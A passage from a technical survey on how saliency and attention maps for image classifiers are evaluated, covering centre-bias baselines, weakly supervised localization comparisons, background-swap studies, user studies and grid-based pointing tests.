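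The centre also does well when the task is to draw a box. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, placed a box covering half the image area in the middle of each ImageNet picture. It failed to reach an IoU of 0.5 with any labelled box in 46.3% of the images. The error was lower for gradients (41.7%) and for Dabkowski and Gal's own method (36.9%), but higher for CAM (48.1%) and LRP (57.8%).

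They also tried a box around the entire image, which had an error of 59.7%. Its IoU with a labelled box is the share of the image that the labelled box covers, so about 40% of the images must have a box that covers more than half the image. Wang and colleagues also said that ImageNet objects often fill most of the frame, but they gave no chance level for the 500 images they kept after excluding the largest objects. The attention mass in their test ranged from 36.3% to 63.7%, and without the average size of the boxes it isn't clear whether the lowest score beat a map that spreads attention evenly.

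Choe and colleagues used a round blob that fades towards the edges as a baseline for whole maps. The blob's width doesn't affect its score, because changing the width doesn't change the order of the pixels. The blob scored 48.9 on ImageNet with MaxBoxAccV2, and 55.9 on CUB and 46.7 on OpenImages with PxAP. CAM scored 62.4, 70.8 and 60.5, a lead of about 14 points on each dataset. Some other maps did worse than the blob. On OpenImages, averaging a ResNet-50's gradients over 50 noisy copies of each picture lowered the score from 53.7 to 39.6, seven points below the blob.

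DeiT's 51.6 is less than three points above the blob's ImageNet score. The gap is approximate because Qin and colleagues used a different selection of images, but it suggests that DeiT's last layer adds little information beyond where objects usually are. DINO's lead of 31 points is far too large to explain this way.

Models can have a centre bias of their own. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models from the CLIP family on photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. Every model was less accurate when the object was away from the centre, by 17.5 to 56.0 percentage points. Because an object under a chair may be harder to see, they also pasted objects of fixed size onto textured backgrounds, and the models tested this way were also less accurate away from the centre.

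They also show a last-layer map in which the CLS token attends mainly to a table in the middle, while the patch tokens pick up a bottle and a socket elsewhere. Such a map would score well on ordinary photographs for the same reason as the blob. Separately scoring images with off-centre objects would expose the problem.

### The same labels for every method

Choe and colleagues compared methods for weakly supervised localization, in which a network trained only on class labels has to locate the object. CAM often marks only the most distinctive part, such as a bird's head. Later methods change the training to spread the map over the rest of the object. Hide-and-Seek (HaS) removes random squares from the training images, and CutMix replaces parts of one image with parts of another. ACoL and ADL hide the brightest features during training, while SPG trains on rough masks made from the network's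 own maps.

The later methods' published gains over CAM came partly from unequal tuning. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), the conference version of the study, Choe and colleagues point out that several papers chose their settings by checking results on the test images. This uses the test labels, even if the network is never trained on them.

In their own comparison, Choe and colleagues tuned all methods on the same images, with 10 per class for ImageNet, about 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages. For each combination of method, dataset and network, they tried 30 random settings and kept the one that did best on those images. They used three convolutional networks, and the table gives the averages across them.

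| Method | ImageNet (MaxBoxAccV2) | CUB (PxAP) | OpenImages (PxAP) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre blob | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |
| CAM (2016) | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| HaS | 62.6 | 68.9 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| ACoL | 61.2 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 60.8 |
| SPG | 62.2 | 69.4 | 59.5 | 63.6 |
| ADL | 61.7 | 69.6 | 57.2 | 62.7 |
| CutMix | 62.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| Model trained on the tuning labels | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |

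The only average gain over CAM on any dataset was HaS's 0.2 points on ImageNet. Part of the apparent progress had come from better classification, because the older score counted an image as correct only if both the class and the box were right. HaS and ACoL classified images 2.8 and 2.3 points more accurately than CAM, although their maps were no better at locating objects.

The last row of the table gives the scores of a network trained to mark objects directly from the tuning images. It had the highest average score on every dataset, but it didn't beat every method with every network. For example, on CUB with VGG, it scored 76.6 and ADL scored 77.3. It overtook CAM with one labelled image per class on CUB and OpenImages, and with three on ImageNet. CUB has 200 bird species, so one image per class still gives the network 200 pictures of birds to learn from, which makes the CUB result less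 surprising.

This model is a useful upper comparison for attention maps. It locates objects well but does not explain any classifier's decision. Papers should also report the number of labels used for tuning as part of the result.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Localization Map*, reached a similar conclusion with a different score. They drew masks for ImageNet validation images and computed each method's IoU at its best threshold. CAM ranked last of five methods on boxes but third on masks, ahead of SPG and CutMix. They described the later methods' progress on masks as marginal.

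### What later tests changed

These results are from 2020, and all the networks were convolutional. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) added three methods built on DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. It used MaxBoxAcc, which requires an IoU of 0.5, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table above.

With human-drawn boxes for tuning, CAM on ResNet-50 scored 70.4% on CUB and 64.1% on ImageNet. On the transformer DeiT-S, TS-CAM scored 89.5% and 66.8%, and SAT scored 91.3% and 70.1%. The finding that nothing beats CAM therefore no longer holds, and the gap is larger on CUB's bird images. But the network changed along with the method, and the comparison includes neither a centre map nor plain attention from DeiT-S, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the new methods. SCM, another DeiT-S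 method, scored 61.8% on ImageNet, below CAM.

The model trained directly on the tuning labels scored 68.7% on ImageNet and 94.0% on CUB by the same metric. SAT scored slightly higher on ImageNet but lower on CUB.

Murtaza and colleagues also objected to the labelled tuning set. Weakly supervised methods are meant for data without hand-drawn boxes, so tuning with boxes gives them help they wouldn't have in practice. MaxBoxAcc even uses the test boxes to pick the best threshold. Murtaza and colleagues instead generated boxes automatically for the tuning images and used them to choose both the model and the threshold. With boxes derived from CLIP, CAM scored 68.0% on CUB and 63.9% on ImageNet, close to its scores with human boxes. With boxes from Selective Search, an older algorithm that merges similar neighbouring areas, CAM scored only 22.8% on CUB.

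Their results also show how much choosing the threshold with the test boxes had inflated the scores. When they chose it on labelled tuning images instead, CAM lost 1.2 points on CUB and 0.2 on ImageNet, and ADL lost about three points on CUB. With a single threshold shared by all images, the effect is small, but it is as large as many of the differences between methods.

Choosing the model without any boxes lowered the score far more. When Murtaza and colleagues selected CAM models by classification accuracy, the score on CUB fell from 70.4% to 29.4%. Localization peaked early in training, then declined while classification was still improving. A researcher who wants to explain a finished classifier can't avoid this problem by picking an earlier version, because the earlier version is a different model.

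### Controls to run

The controls below test only whether a map follows the labelled object.

| Control | What to do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Centre map | Score a fixed blob on the same images | A good score that comes only from objects being in the middle |
| Untrained network | Draw the same kind of map from random weights | A good score that comes from the architecture or from edges in the picture |
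| Shuffled maps | Score each label against another image's map | A good score that comes from the model's usual attention pattern |
| Moved box | Score the same map against a box of equal size elsewhere | A good score that any region of that size would get |
| Held-out images | Choose the threshold, head and layer on separate labelled images | A good score that comes from fitting these choices to the test labels |

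The centre map's attention mass score depends on its width, because a narrower blob puts more of its weight on central objects. The width should be the one that scores best on held-out images, so that the baseline is as hard to beat as possible.

An untrained network is most useful for testing methods that pass a signal back to the pixels. *Restricting the Flow* includes a related check, which replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. Maps from LRP and guided backpropagation stayed similar even after much of the network was random, so they could hardly be explaining what it had learned. The untrained baseline is easier for raw attention to beat, because an untrained transformer scores close to chance, as in the DINO test.

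Shuffled maps are a stricter test for attention because they keep the model's centre bias, its typical sharpness and any artifact that always appears in the same place. For attention mass, there is no need to shuffle anything. If āᵢ is the average attention at pixel i, and mᵢ is the fraction of images whose mask covers that pixel, the average over all pairings of maps and masks is

shuffled mass = Σᵢ āᵢ mᵢ

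Suppose the middle quarter of the image receives half the attention on average, and object masks cover any given pixel in 60% of images if it is in that quarter and 15% if it is outside. The average object then covers 26% of the image, which is the score expected by chance, but maps shuffled between images score 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 15 = 37.5%. A real score of 40% is about one and a half times chance, but only 2.5 points of it depend on matching each map with the right image. If different classes tend to appear in different places, shuffling maps only within each class gives a stricter baseline.

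Moving the box works best for small objects. A box that takes up 70% of the image's width and height covers the middle wherever it goes, and overlaps heavily with its original position. If the map is bright in the middle, the moved box will score almost as well as the real one, even if the map follows the object perfectly. Large objects should therefore have their own row in the results, or the test should leave them out.

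Held-out images matter more as the number of choices grows. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* used them to set each method's threshold for drawing boxes. The best threshold was five times the map's mean for gradients and one and a half times for excitation backprop without subtraction, so a single fixed threshold would have favoured one method. Choosing a head on the test images can also inflate its score. If ViT-Base's 144 heads were equally good and their scores varied independently, with a standard deviation of 20 points between images, the best head on 200 test images would seem about 3.7 points better than it is.

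## When the labelled object is not what the model used

A map that beats all these controls does follow the labelled object. The most serious objection to localization scores accepts this, but denies that following the object makes a map a good explanation. The argument has four premises:

1. A mask or box records what an annotator named and outlined. The annotator knew nothing about the model.
2. A model can reach the right answer from the background, from a mark left by a scanner, or from one small part of the object.
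3. A faithful map of such a model is bright wherever that evidence lies, so it overlaps poorly with the label.
4. A map that always outlines the main object overlaps well with the label, whatever the model used.

Ranking maps by localization score can therefore put an unfaithful map above a faithful one. For this reason, Mucsányi and colleagues don't accept CAM's better fit to ImageNet boxes as evidence that CAM explains a classifier better than gradient-based methods do.

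The first premise describes how people make datasets. The third holds for every score if the evidence the model used is in the background. If that evidence is one part of the object, the premise holds for IoU but not for attention mass. The second and fourth premises are about real models and real maps, so they need empirical support.

### Why water can score higher than a duck's feet

If a method scores each kind of patch by the probability that it comes from a picture of a duck, water can score higher than the duck's feet, and then no threshold recovers the duck's mask. Choe and colleagues proved that some threshold works if and only if no background patch scores higher than a duck patch. If that condition holds, the threshold can go between the lowest duck score and the highest background score. If a threshold works, all the duck patches are on or above it and all the background patches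 are on or below it, so no background patch scores higher than a duck patch.

If ducks appear in half the images, the score is

p(duck | patch) = share in duck images / (share in duck images + share in other images)

where "share" is the fraction of all patches that are of this kind. The figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of patch | Share in duck images | Share in other images | Probability of a duck picture |
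|---|---|---|---|
| Duck's head | 3% | 0.1% | 0.97 |
| Water | 40% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Duck's feet | 2% | 1% | 0.67 |

A threshold of 0.9 keeps only the head, 0.75 keeps the head and the water, and 0.6 keeps everything. No threshold keeps the head and feet without the water.

Now suppose we add pictures of empty lakes until water fills 40% of the other images as well. The score for water drops to 0.50, and a threshold of 0.6 outlines the duck. The problem was how much more common water was in duck pictures than elsewhere, not the amount of water, since duck pictures still contain 20 times as much water as feet. Choe and colleagues also suggest collecting pictures in which the feet take up more space. With the original amount of water, the feet would have to fill at least 4% of the patches in duck images for their score to match water's.

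In the original training pictures, water is better evidence of a duck than feet are, and a classifier can use that pattern. A map of these scores therefore contains no mistake, even though comparing it with the mask counts the water as an error. Adding pictures of empty lakes to the training data produces a different classifier rather than fixing the explanation of the first one.

The lemma scores each patch separately, which limits what it implies for transformers, because by the later layers the token at the duck's feet may also carry information about its body. The lemma explains why a map of the evidence for a class can miss part of the object even when the map is exactly right, but it doesn't prove that attention must fail to separate a duck from a lake. DINO's maps, for example, follow objects closely even though its training used no labels.

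### Objects on other backgrounds

To find out how much real classifiers depend on the background, researchers cut objects out of photographs and paste them onto other scenes. ImageNet-9, a dataset of this kind, groups ImageNet classes into nine broad categories. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes three of its versions. Only-FG keeps the object and neutralises the background, Mixed-Same puts the object on a background from its own category, and Mixed-Rand chooses the background without regard to category. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both involve pasting and contain the same object at the same place and size, so a difference in accuracy between them should come from the background's connection with the category.

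In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) used ImageNet-S masks to move objects onto photographs of scenes and textures, and onto backgrounds of plain white, plain black or random noise. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of five of their 13 models: three transformers, then two convolutional networks.

| Model | Original photograph | Plain or noise | Other scene or texture |
|---|---|---|---|
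| ViT-L | 81.8 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 83.6 | 75.1 | 70.8 |
| MaxViT-T | 84.5 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6 | 69.5 | 66.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8 | 79.5 | 75.3 |

ViT-L, the plain vision transformer, lost 18.0 points on real backgrounds, almost twice as much as ConvNeXt-L. But every model in the table still recognised most objects against unrelated backgrounds, so the background usually adds to the evidence from the object rather than replacing it.

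Some classes show much larger effects than the averages. Across all the models, accuracy on "maypole" fell from 98.4% to 10.2%, and on "neck brace" from 73.7% to 0.4%. These two figures probably exaggerate the role of scenery. Piekarek and Szyc's annotators rated both classes "questionable" for how well they survive being moved. Cutting out a neck brace along its mask treats the person wearing it as background and removes them. An attention test with the same mask would count attention on the wearer as a miss.

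With only the best-rated classes included, ViT-L's loss shrank to 12.3 points and ConvNeXt-L's to 4.9. Even among these classes, "buckle" fell from 83.3% to 31.5% in a selection of models. But "typewriter keyboard" rose from 54.2% to 74.3%, perhaps because its usual surroundings contain other things that a classifier could name.

Pasting an object into a photograph can itself confuse a classifier, for instance by creating unnatural edges. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, controlled for this by also pasting each object back into its own photograph. Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers then changed by more than 8 out of 800. On the main set of test photographs, six of 20 classifiers failed this check, which suggests that some of the lost accuracy in uncontrolled tests comes from the pasting.

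Li took eight kinds of animal and vehicle from COCO and combined each with eight backgrounds. Li then used twenty ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest pairing, the one that gave each object a different background and produced the lowest accuracy. On new photographs, the 14 other classifiers that had passed the check averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. The drop isn't an accident of the search, because the search used neither these classifiers nor these photographs. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea caused much of the drop. Without those objects and backgrounds, it was about three points.

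The effect of a background varied widely between objects. Li compared objects on each background with the same objects on flat grey, using the same 20 classifiers used to choose the pairing. Airplanes lost 51.3 points in front of a building but only 4.2 in front of clouds. Dogs lost at most 2.1 points on any background.

These results partly confirm the second premise. Backgrounds clearly affect the answer, but none of the 64 combinations beat flat grey by a clear margin, not even airplanes against the sky. Buildings therefore seem to have misled Li's classifiers more than the sky helped them, unless the grey itself resembled an overcast sky. A classifier that misses an airplane in front of a building may still recognise that airplane by its wings in an ordinary photograph.

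### Accurate models with poor maps

If good models relied on the right parts of an image and maps reliably showed this, better models should get higher localization scores. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested this in nine convolutional networks and two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L. The 11 models had 7 to 303 million parameters and learned three two-way classification tasks, one on pet photographs and two on chest X-rays. One set of X-rays has masks of COVID-19 infection, and the other has masks of pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

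None of the five explanation methods used attention weights. Three used gradients with respect to the pixels, and one was Grad-CAM. The last, feature permutation, swaps the contents of a patch between images and records how much the model's performance drops.

Larger models did not consistently localize better. Across 90 comparisons of different-sized models from the same family, the largest model was significantly better in 11. In another 31, the models differed significantly but a smaller one matched or beat the largest, and in the remaining 48 there was no significant difference. Even the significant differences were mostly very small. Pretraining on other images did not consistently improve localization either, with a clear gain in only 15 of 60 comparisons.

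The table compares the rank accuracy of all these maps with the score an unrelated map would get, which is the average share of the image that the mask covers. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. The table leaves out one model's results on the first two datasets because its training failed to converge on them.

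| Images | AUC of the models | Rank accuracy of the maps | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99–1.00 | 0.195–0.377 | 0.181 |
| Pets | 0.98–1.00 | 0.293–0.458 | 0.297 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.77–0.87 | 0.009–0.033 | 0.014 |

The pneumothorax scores look alarmingly low, and Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may be relying on imaging artefacts or other cues outside the marked area. Such shortcuts exist in medical images. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that, in one collection of brain scans, a classifier can predict the type of tumour from cues outside the tumour. But when a mask covers 1.4% of the X-ray, any unrelated map will score near zero, and some of the pneumothorax maps scored twice as high as an unrelated map would.

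The low scores on the pet photographs may reflect the maps, the models or both. The models told the two classes apart almost perfectly, yet most of their maps scored within a few points of chance. The models probably did not all recognise pets mainly by the furniture. Cedro and Chlebus also found that most gradient-based maps changed little when they shuffled the pixels of a photograph, which destroys the animal's shape.

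Their second metric, Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP), is meant for maps that have negative values as well as positive ones:

DPP = (share of positive weight inside the mask + share of negative weight outside it) / 2

For an object that covers a fraction q of the image, an unrelated map with both positive and negative values scores (q + 1 − q)/2 = 0.5, whatever the object's size. A map without negative values gets 0 instead of 1 − q for the second share, so its chance level is q/2. Cedro and Chlebus give this chance level as 0. On the pet images it is about 0.15, which makes Grad-CAM's scores of 0.155 to 0.225 look much less impressive. Attention maps have no negative values either, so the same correction would apply to them.

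### Heatmaps and the people who use them

Defenders of localization scores can reply that explanations are for people, so agreement with what people see is valuable in itself. If so, people should do better with maps that fit the object well. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* by asking 320 lay participants to judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled a picture correctly.

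All participants saw the picture, the network's predicted label and its confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map or an extremal perturbation map, which is made by searching for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high. Others saw a map from a separate network that was trained to highlight the most prominent object and had no access to the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training pictures with the predicted label. A third of the test pictures had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the rest had been altered almost invisibly to fool the network.

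| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The prominent-object map is a real example of the fourth premise. It can't explain the classifier's answer, yet people who used it did about as well as people who used Grad-CAM. On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant.

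Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people were more accurate on pictures where the map fitted the annotator's box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for drawing a sufficiently accurate box. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between pictures. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

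The design may understate the relationship. Some combinations of picture and map had only two viewers, so their accuracy figures were noisy, which weakens any measured correlation. The analysis also included only pictures that the network had labelled correctly, so the right judgement was always to accept the label. A well-placed map might help people notice a wrong label, but this comparison couldn't detect that.

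Heatmaps did help in one setting, unaltered ImageNet pictures weighted to match how often easy and hard cases occur. There, people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for those who saw only the model's confidence. So a map can help people, but how well it fits a box is a poor guide to how useful it will be. The reply is stronger if the task is only to find objects, because then the map doesn't need to explain anything and a mask is the right comparison.

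### Reading the score as a test of the model

Another reply is to keep the localization score but use it to assess the model instead of the map. If a map is known to be faithful, a low score shows that the model uses evidence outside the labelled object. Bach and colleagues interpreted relevance outside their bounding boxes this way. The reasoning is sound, but it requires showing that the map is faithful for the model under test.

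Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, show how much a score can change while the model performs about equally well. They trained a convolutional network to detect conditions in chest X-rays, then made two further versions for each condition. They trained one with an added penalty for differences between the network's Grad-CAM map and the radiologists' mask, and the other with a penalty that used the inverted mask, which rewarded maps that avoided the marked area. The hit rate in the table is the pointing-game score, with the mask as the target.

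| Condition | Version of the network | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Trained towards the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Trained away from the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged centre of the chest | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Trained towards the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Trained away from the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

For the enlarged chest centre, two networks with the same AUC had hit rates of 0.93 and 0.00 under the same explanation method. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such a score evaluates the model and the method together, so a poor score may be due to the model. That is correct, but the experiment leaves two explanations open. The networks may have learned to use different parts of the X-ray, or the penalty may have changed the gradients that Grad-CAM uses without much changing the evidence the network uses. The reply depends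 on the first explanation, which only an intervention on the image or the network can establish.

Transformers had this problem too. In further experiments with four other explanation methods, the average score gap between versions trained towards and away from the mask was larger for two vision transformers than for a convolutional network. So a researcher who trains a transformer to have object-shaped maps shouldn't use the improved score as evidence that the model now relies on the object.

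### A score that depends on the model

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) turn the objection into a general rule they call model relativism. A measure of explanation quality should not rank the same explanation highest for every model. Comparison with a fixed mask breaks this rule. If one classifier recognises birds by their heads and another by their wings, comparison with a mask of the whole bird still ranks the same map highest for both.

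An alternative, AXE, rates an explanation by how well the features it names predict the model's answer. For each case, it takes the few features the explanation ranks highest, finds the cases with the most similar values for those features, and predicts the answer the model gave for most of them. The score is the share of correct predictions. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever the first of two unrelated numbers is positive. An explanation that names the first number scores close to 1, because cases with similar first numbers get the same answer. An explanation that names the second number scores about 0.5, no better than guessing.

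Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that discriminated by sex or race but had been built so that common explanation methods would identify harmless features instead. In all ten tests, AXE scored the accurate explanations higher than the misleading ones. Two measures based on perturbing the inputs did so in only half of their tests combined.

All of this was done on tables of data, where a column such as income means the same thing in every row. In photographs, the patch at a given position may show a sail in one picture and a cloud in the next, so an image version would first have to match patches by content.

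A deeper problem is that a feature can predict the model's answer without having caused it. Suppose half the pictures in a collection show boats, and water appears in 95% of the boat pictures but only 5% of the others. A model that uses only the boat classifies every picture correctly. An explanation that highlights the boat scores 1.00 on AXE, but one that highlights the water still scores 0.95, although the model doesn't use the water. AXE satisfies model relativism, yet it barely separates the two explanations in the kind of case that makes masks unreliable. Model relativism is a good reason not to treat a mask as the correct explanation, but a score can satisfy it without testing what the model used.

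### Using masks to look for shortcuts

Masks can still help expose shortcuts. If a model's maps fit the labels well for most classes but poorly for "boat", it makes sense to investigate "boat" first. But a high score for a class doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the map may not show what the model used.

The mask is more informative when researchers use it to change the picture. Li's composites and ImageNet-BG both use masks to cut out the objects, and both measure the classifier's predictions on the altered images. Researchers can therefore learn that airplanes become hard to recognise in front of buildings without assuming that an attention map is faithful.

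Such swaps could also improve localization tests by helping researchers choose the images. Li's results suggest that dogs would be a much safer choice than airplanes, since classifiers recognise dogs about equally well on any background. A researcher could paste each object onto several unrelated backgrounds and keep only the objects that the model under test still recognises. The object alone is then enough for the right answer, so a map with most of its weight outside the object is suspect. It could still be right, because the model may have also used the background in the original photograph.

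## Images built so that the right region is known

Moving an object to new backgrounds can't show for certain what a model used in the original photograph, so some researchers build images in which they know beforehand where the evidence for an answer lies. A map that misses that region is much more likely to be wrong than one that misses an annotator's outline.

### Four photographs in one grid

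The grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, joins photographs of different classes into one image. A typical grid has four, say a boat, a dog, a typewriter and a duck. The researcher computes a map for each of the four classes in turn. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, give the score for the photograph in cell i as

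Lᵢ = (positive attribution in cell i) / (positive attribution in the whole grid)

This is the attention mass measure with a whole photograph as the labelled region. A map that lies entirely in the correct cell scores 100%, and one spread evenly over the four cells scores 25%.

Counting the whole photograph as correct avoids the main objection to object masks. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a faithful map highlights the water, which still counts as correct because it is in the same cell as the boat. The grid also removes the advantage of large, central objects. Each cell covers a quarter of the image, so a fixed blob in the middle overlaps all four equally and scores 25%. But the test can't show whether a map highlights the boat or the water.

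The test also assumes that the other three photographs contain no evidence for the class. To make this likely, Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence when shown each one alone. The assumption can still fail, as it did in one of their grids with two kinds of dog, where the score for one dog depended partly on the features of the other. A map that marks both dogs in that grid loses points even though it may be faithful.

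Rao and colleagues ran the test on seven convolutional networks. When most gradient-based methods traced an answer back to the pixels, positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. One of these methods, integrated gradients, averages the gradients over a series of images between a blank one and the real one. When applied at the last convolutional layer, where researchers normally compute Grad-CAM, it did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from explaining only the last part of the network.

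Blurring the maps also raised their grid scores. On the network VGG19, integrated gradients at the pixel level overtook Grad-CAM after smoothing with a window 257 pixels wide. The window is wider than one of the 224-pixel photographs, so a high grid score doesn't require fine detail.

LRP scored highest, but only with settings that favour positive contributions. Rao and colleagues think these settings do well because they neglect negative contributions in the middle of the network. If so, a method can improve its grid score by leaving out part of the computation it is meant to explain.

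### Why raw attention always averages 25%

Raw attention and rollout are class-agnostic, so each gives a single map for all four questions. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ be the shares of that map in the four cells. When the researcher asks about the class in cell 1, the score is s₁, and when the researcher asks about cell 2, it is s₂. Since the shares add up to 1, the average over the four questions is

(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) / 4 = 1/4

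For example, if a map puts 70% of its weight on the boat, 15% on the dog, 10% on the typewriter and 5% on the duck, those percentages are its four scores, and they average 25%. A map that outlines all four objects perfectly also averages 25%, as does a map from an untrained network.

The grid test measures whether a map changes correctly with the class. Raw attention can't do this by definition, so the test can't distinguish good raw attention maps from bad ones. A paper that reports 25% for raw attention and 50% for a gradient-weighted method has shown that the gradient-weighted maps are class-specific, but the 25% was certain before the experiment.

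A class-agnostic map is certain to average 25% only if the test uses each of the four cells as the target equally often. If the target is always the top left cell, the average can be higher or lower, depending on how much the model attends to that corner.

### The grid test on vision transformers

*How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) applied the grid test to vision transformers and found that the test scores depend heavily on how the final classifier was trained. The researchers froze each network and trained a single layer on top to turn its features into class scores, using one of two losses. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, makes the classes compete by converting their scores into probabilities that add up to one. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

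The table gives the grid scores in per cent. B-cos transformers are designed so that each layer's weights tend to align with its input, and the network therefore produces its own explanation map.

| Network and its training | Map | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, labels | Chefer and colleagues | 34 | 50 |
| ViT-Base, DINO | Chefer and colleagues | 31 | 43 |
| ViT-Base, MoCo v3 | Chefer and colleagues | 48 | 52 |
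| B-cos ViT-Base, labels | Built in | 61 | 84 |
| B-cos ViT-Small, DINO | Built in | 47 | 80 |

With cross-entropy, the maps from Chefer and colleagues' method scored only 6 to 23 points above the 25% that any class-agnostic map would get. Switching to binary cross-entropy raised the score of the label-trained ViT-Base by 16 points but hardly changed its accuracy, which went from 73.2% to 72.8%.

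The likely reason is that cross-entropy depends only on the differences between class scores. Suppose the boat's cell contributes 6 to the "boat" score and each of the other three cells contributes 1. The boat's cell then has 6/9 of the attribution, or 67%. Now suppose that in another classifier, each of those three cells contributes 10 more to the score of every class. All the scores rise by 30, so the probabilities stay the same, but the boat's cell has only 6/39 of the attribution, or 15%.

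Gairola and colleagues built two classifiers that differ in this way but always give the same predictions. In their example, where the target class was bighorn sheep, LRP's grid score was 65.7% with one classifier and 11.9% with the other. Binary cross-entropy doesn't allow this difference, because it penalises a classifier for raising the scores of the wrong classes.

Baniecki and colleagues argued that a localization score evaluates the model and the explanation method together. The bighorn example shows that even two models with identical predictions can get very different scores. The lower-scoring map isn't necessarily wrong, because the class score it explains includes the added amounts. But most people want to know why the model chose "boat" over "dog", and the added amounts have no effect on that choice.

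The difference barely showed on ordinary images. For the label-trained ViT-Base, changing the loss raised the share of attribution inside ImageNet's bounding boxes only from 71.0% to 72.1%. Most ImageNet pictures have one main object, so a map can highlight it without being class-specific.

Gairola and colleagues report that rollout's grid score rose by 0.4 to 4.8 points with binary cross-entropy, which is hard to explain. Freezing the network also freezes its attention, so rollout should give the same maps and average 25% with either classifier. Testing the two classifiers on different grids can't be the whole reason, because every grid averages 25%. Perhaps the evaluation scored only some of the cells, or used a version of rollout that depends on the class. In any case, the increase isn't evidence that the new loss improved the attention maps.

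A broader objection is that a grid of four photographs may be too different from the training images for the model to behave normally (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023, *FunnyBirds*). Transformers also need a position vector for each patch. A 448×448-pixel grid has 784 patches of 16×16 pixels, but a transformer trained on 224×224-pixel images has learned position vectors for only 196. The researcher therefore has to interpolate the position vectors or shrink each photograph to half its width and height.

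Even small changes to an image can affect the maps. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) rotated an image by 5 degrees and shifted it by 20 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically. Two existing methods for transformers, AttnLRP and LeGrad, then highlighted different features.

The 99% confidence rule only partly addresses this objection, because it applies to individual photographs before they go into the grid. It would be better to keep only the grids in which the model still ranks all four classes above all other classes.

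### Cutting the connections between photographs

The ordinary grid test has a limitation. If a map for one dog also marks another dog in the grid, the test can't show whether the map is wrong or the model used both dogs. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) solves this problem with a test called DiFull, which changes the network as well as the image. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the final classifier, so it can't affect the class scores of the others. If a map for one photograph's score marks any other photograph, that is an error in the map.

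DiFull also puts two images of the same class, such as butterflies, in opposite corners. The answer for the top-left butterfly can't depend on the one in the bottom right, so a method that marks both is detecting butterflies in general instead of explaining that answer.

Grad-CAM fails in this way because it averages the gradient of each feature over the whole grid and uses that average as the feature's weight everywhere. It therefore highlights features typical of butterflies in both corners. If it highlighted them equally, half of the attribution would be on a photograph that had no influence. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes, also did poorly, because a single random mask can cover pieces of several photographs.

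Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull because the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is always zero. Even the noisy pixel-level maps that did little better than chance in the ordinary grid test passed. Rao and colleagues call DiFull a necessary but not sufficient test, since it can't check whether a map marks the right place within the correct photograph.

DiPart is a less artificial version of DiFull. The convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each classifier uses only the features at its own photograph's position. Features near a border can therefore still contain information from the neighbouring photograph. The results were very similar to DiFull's.

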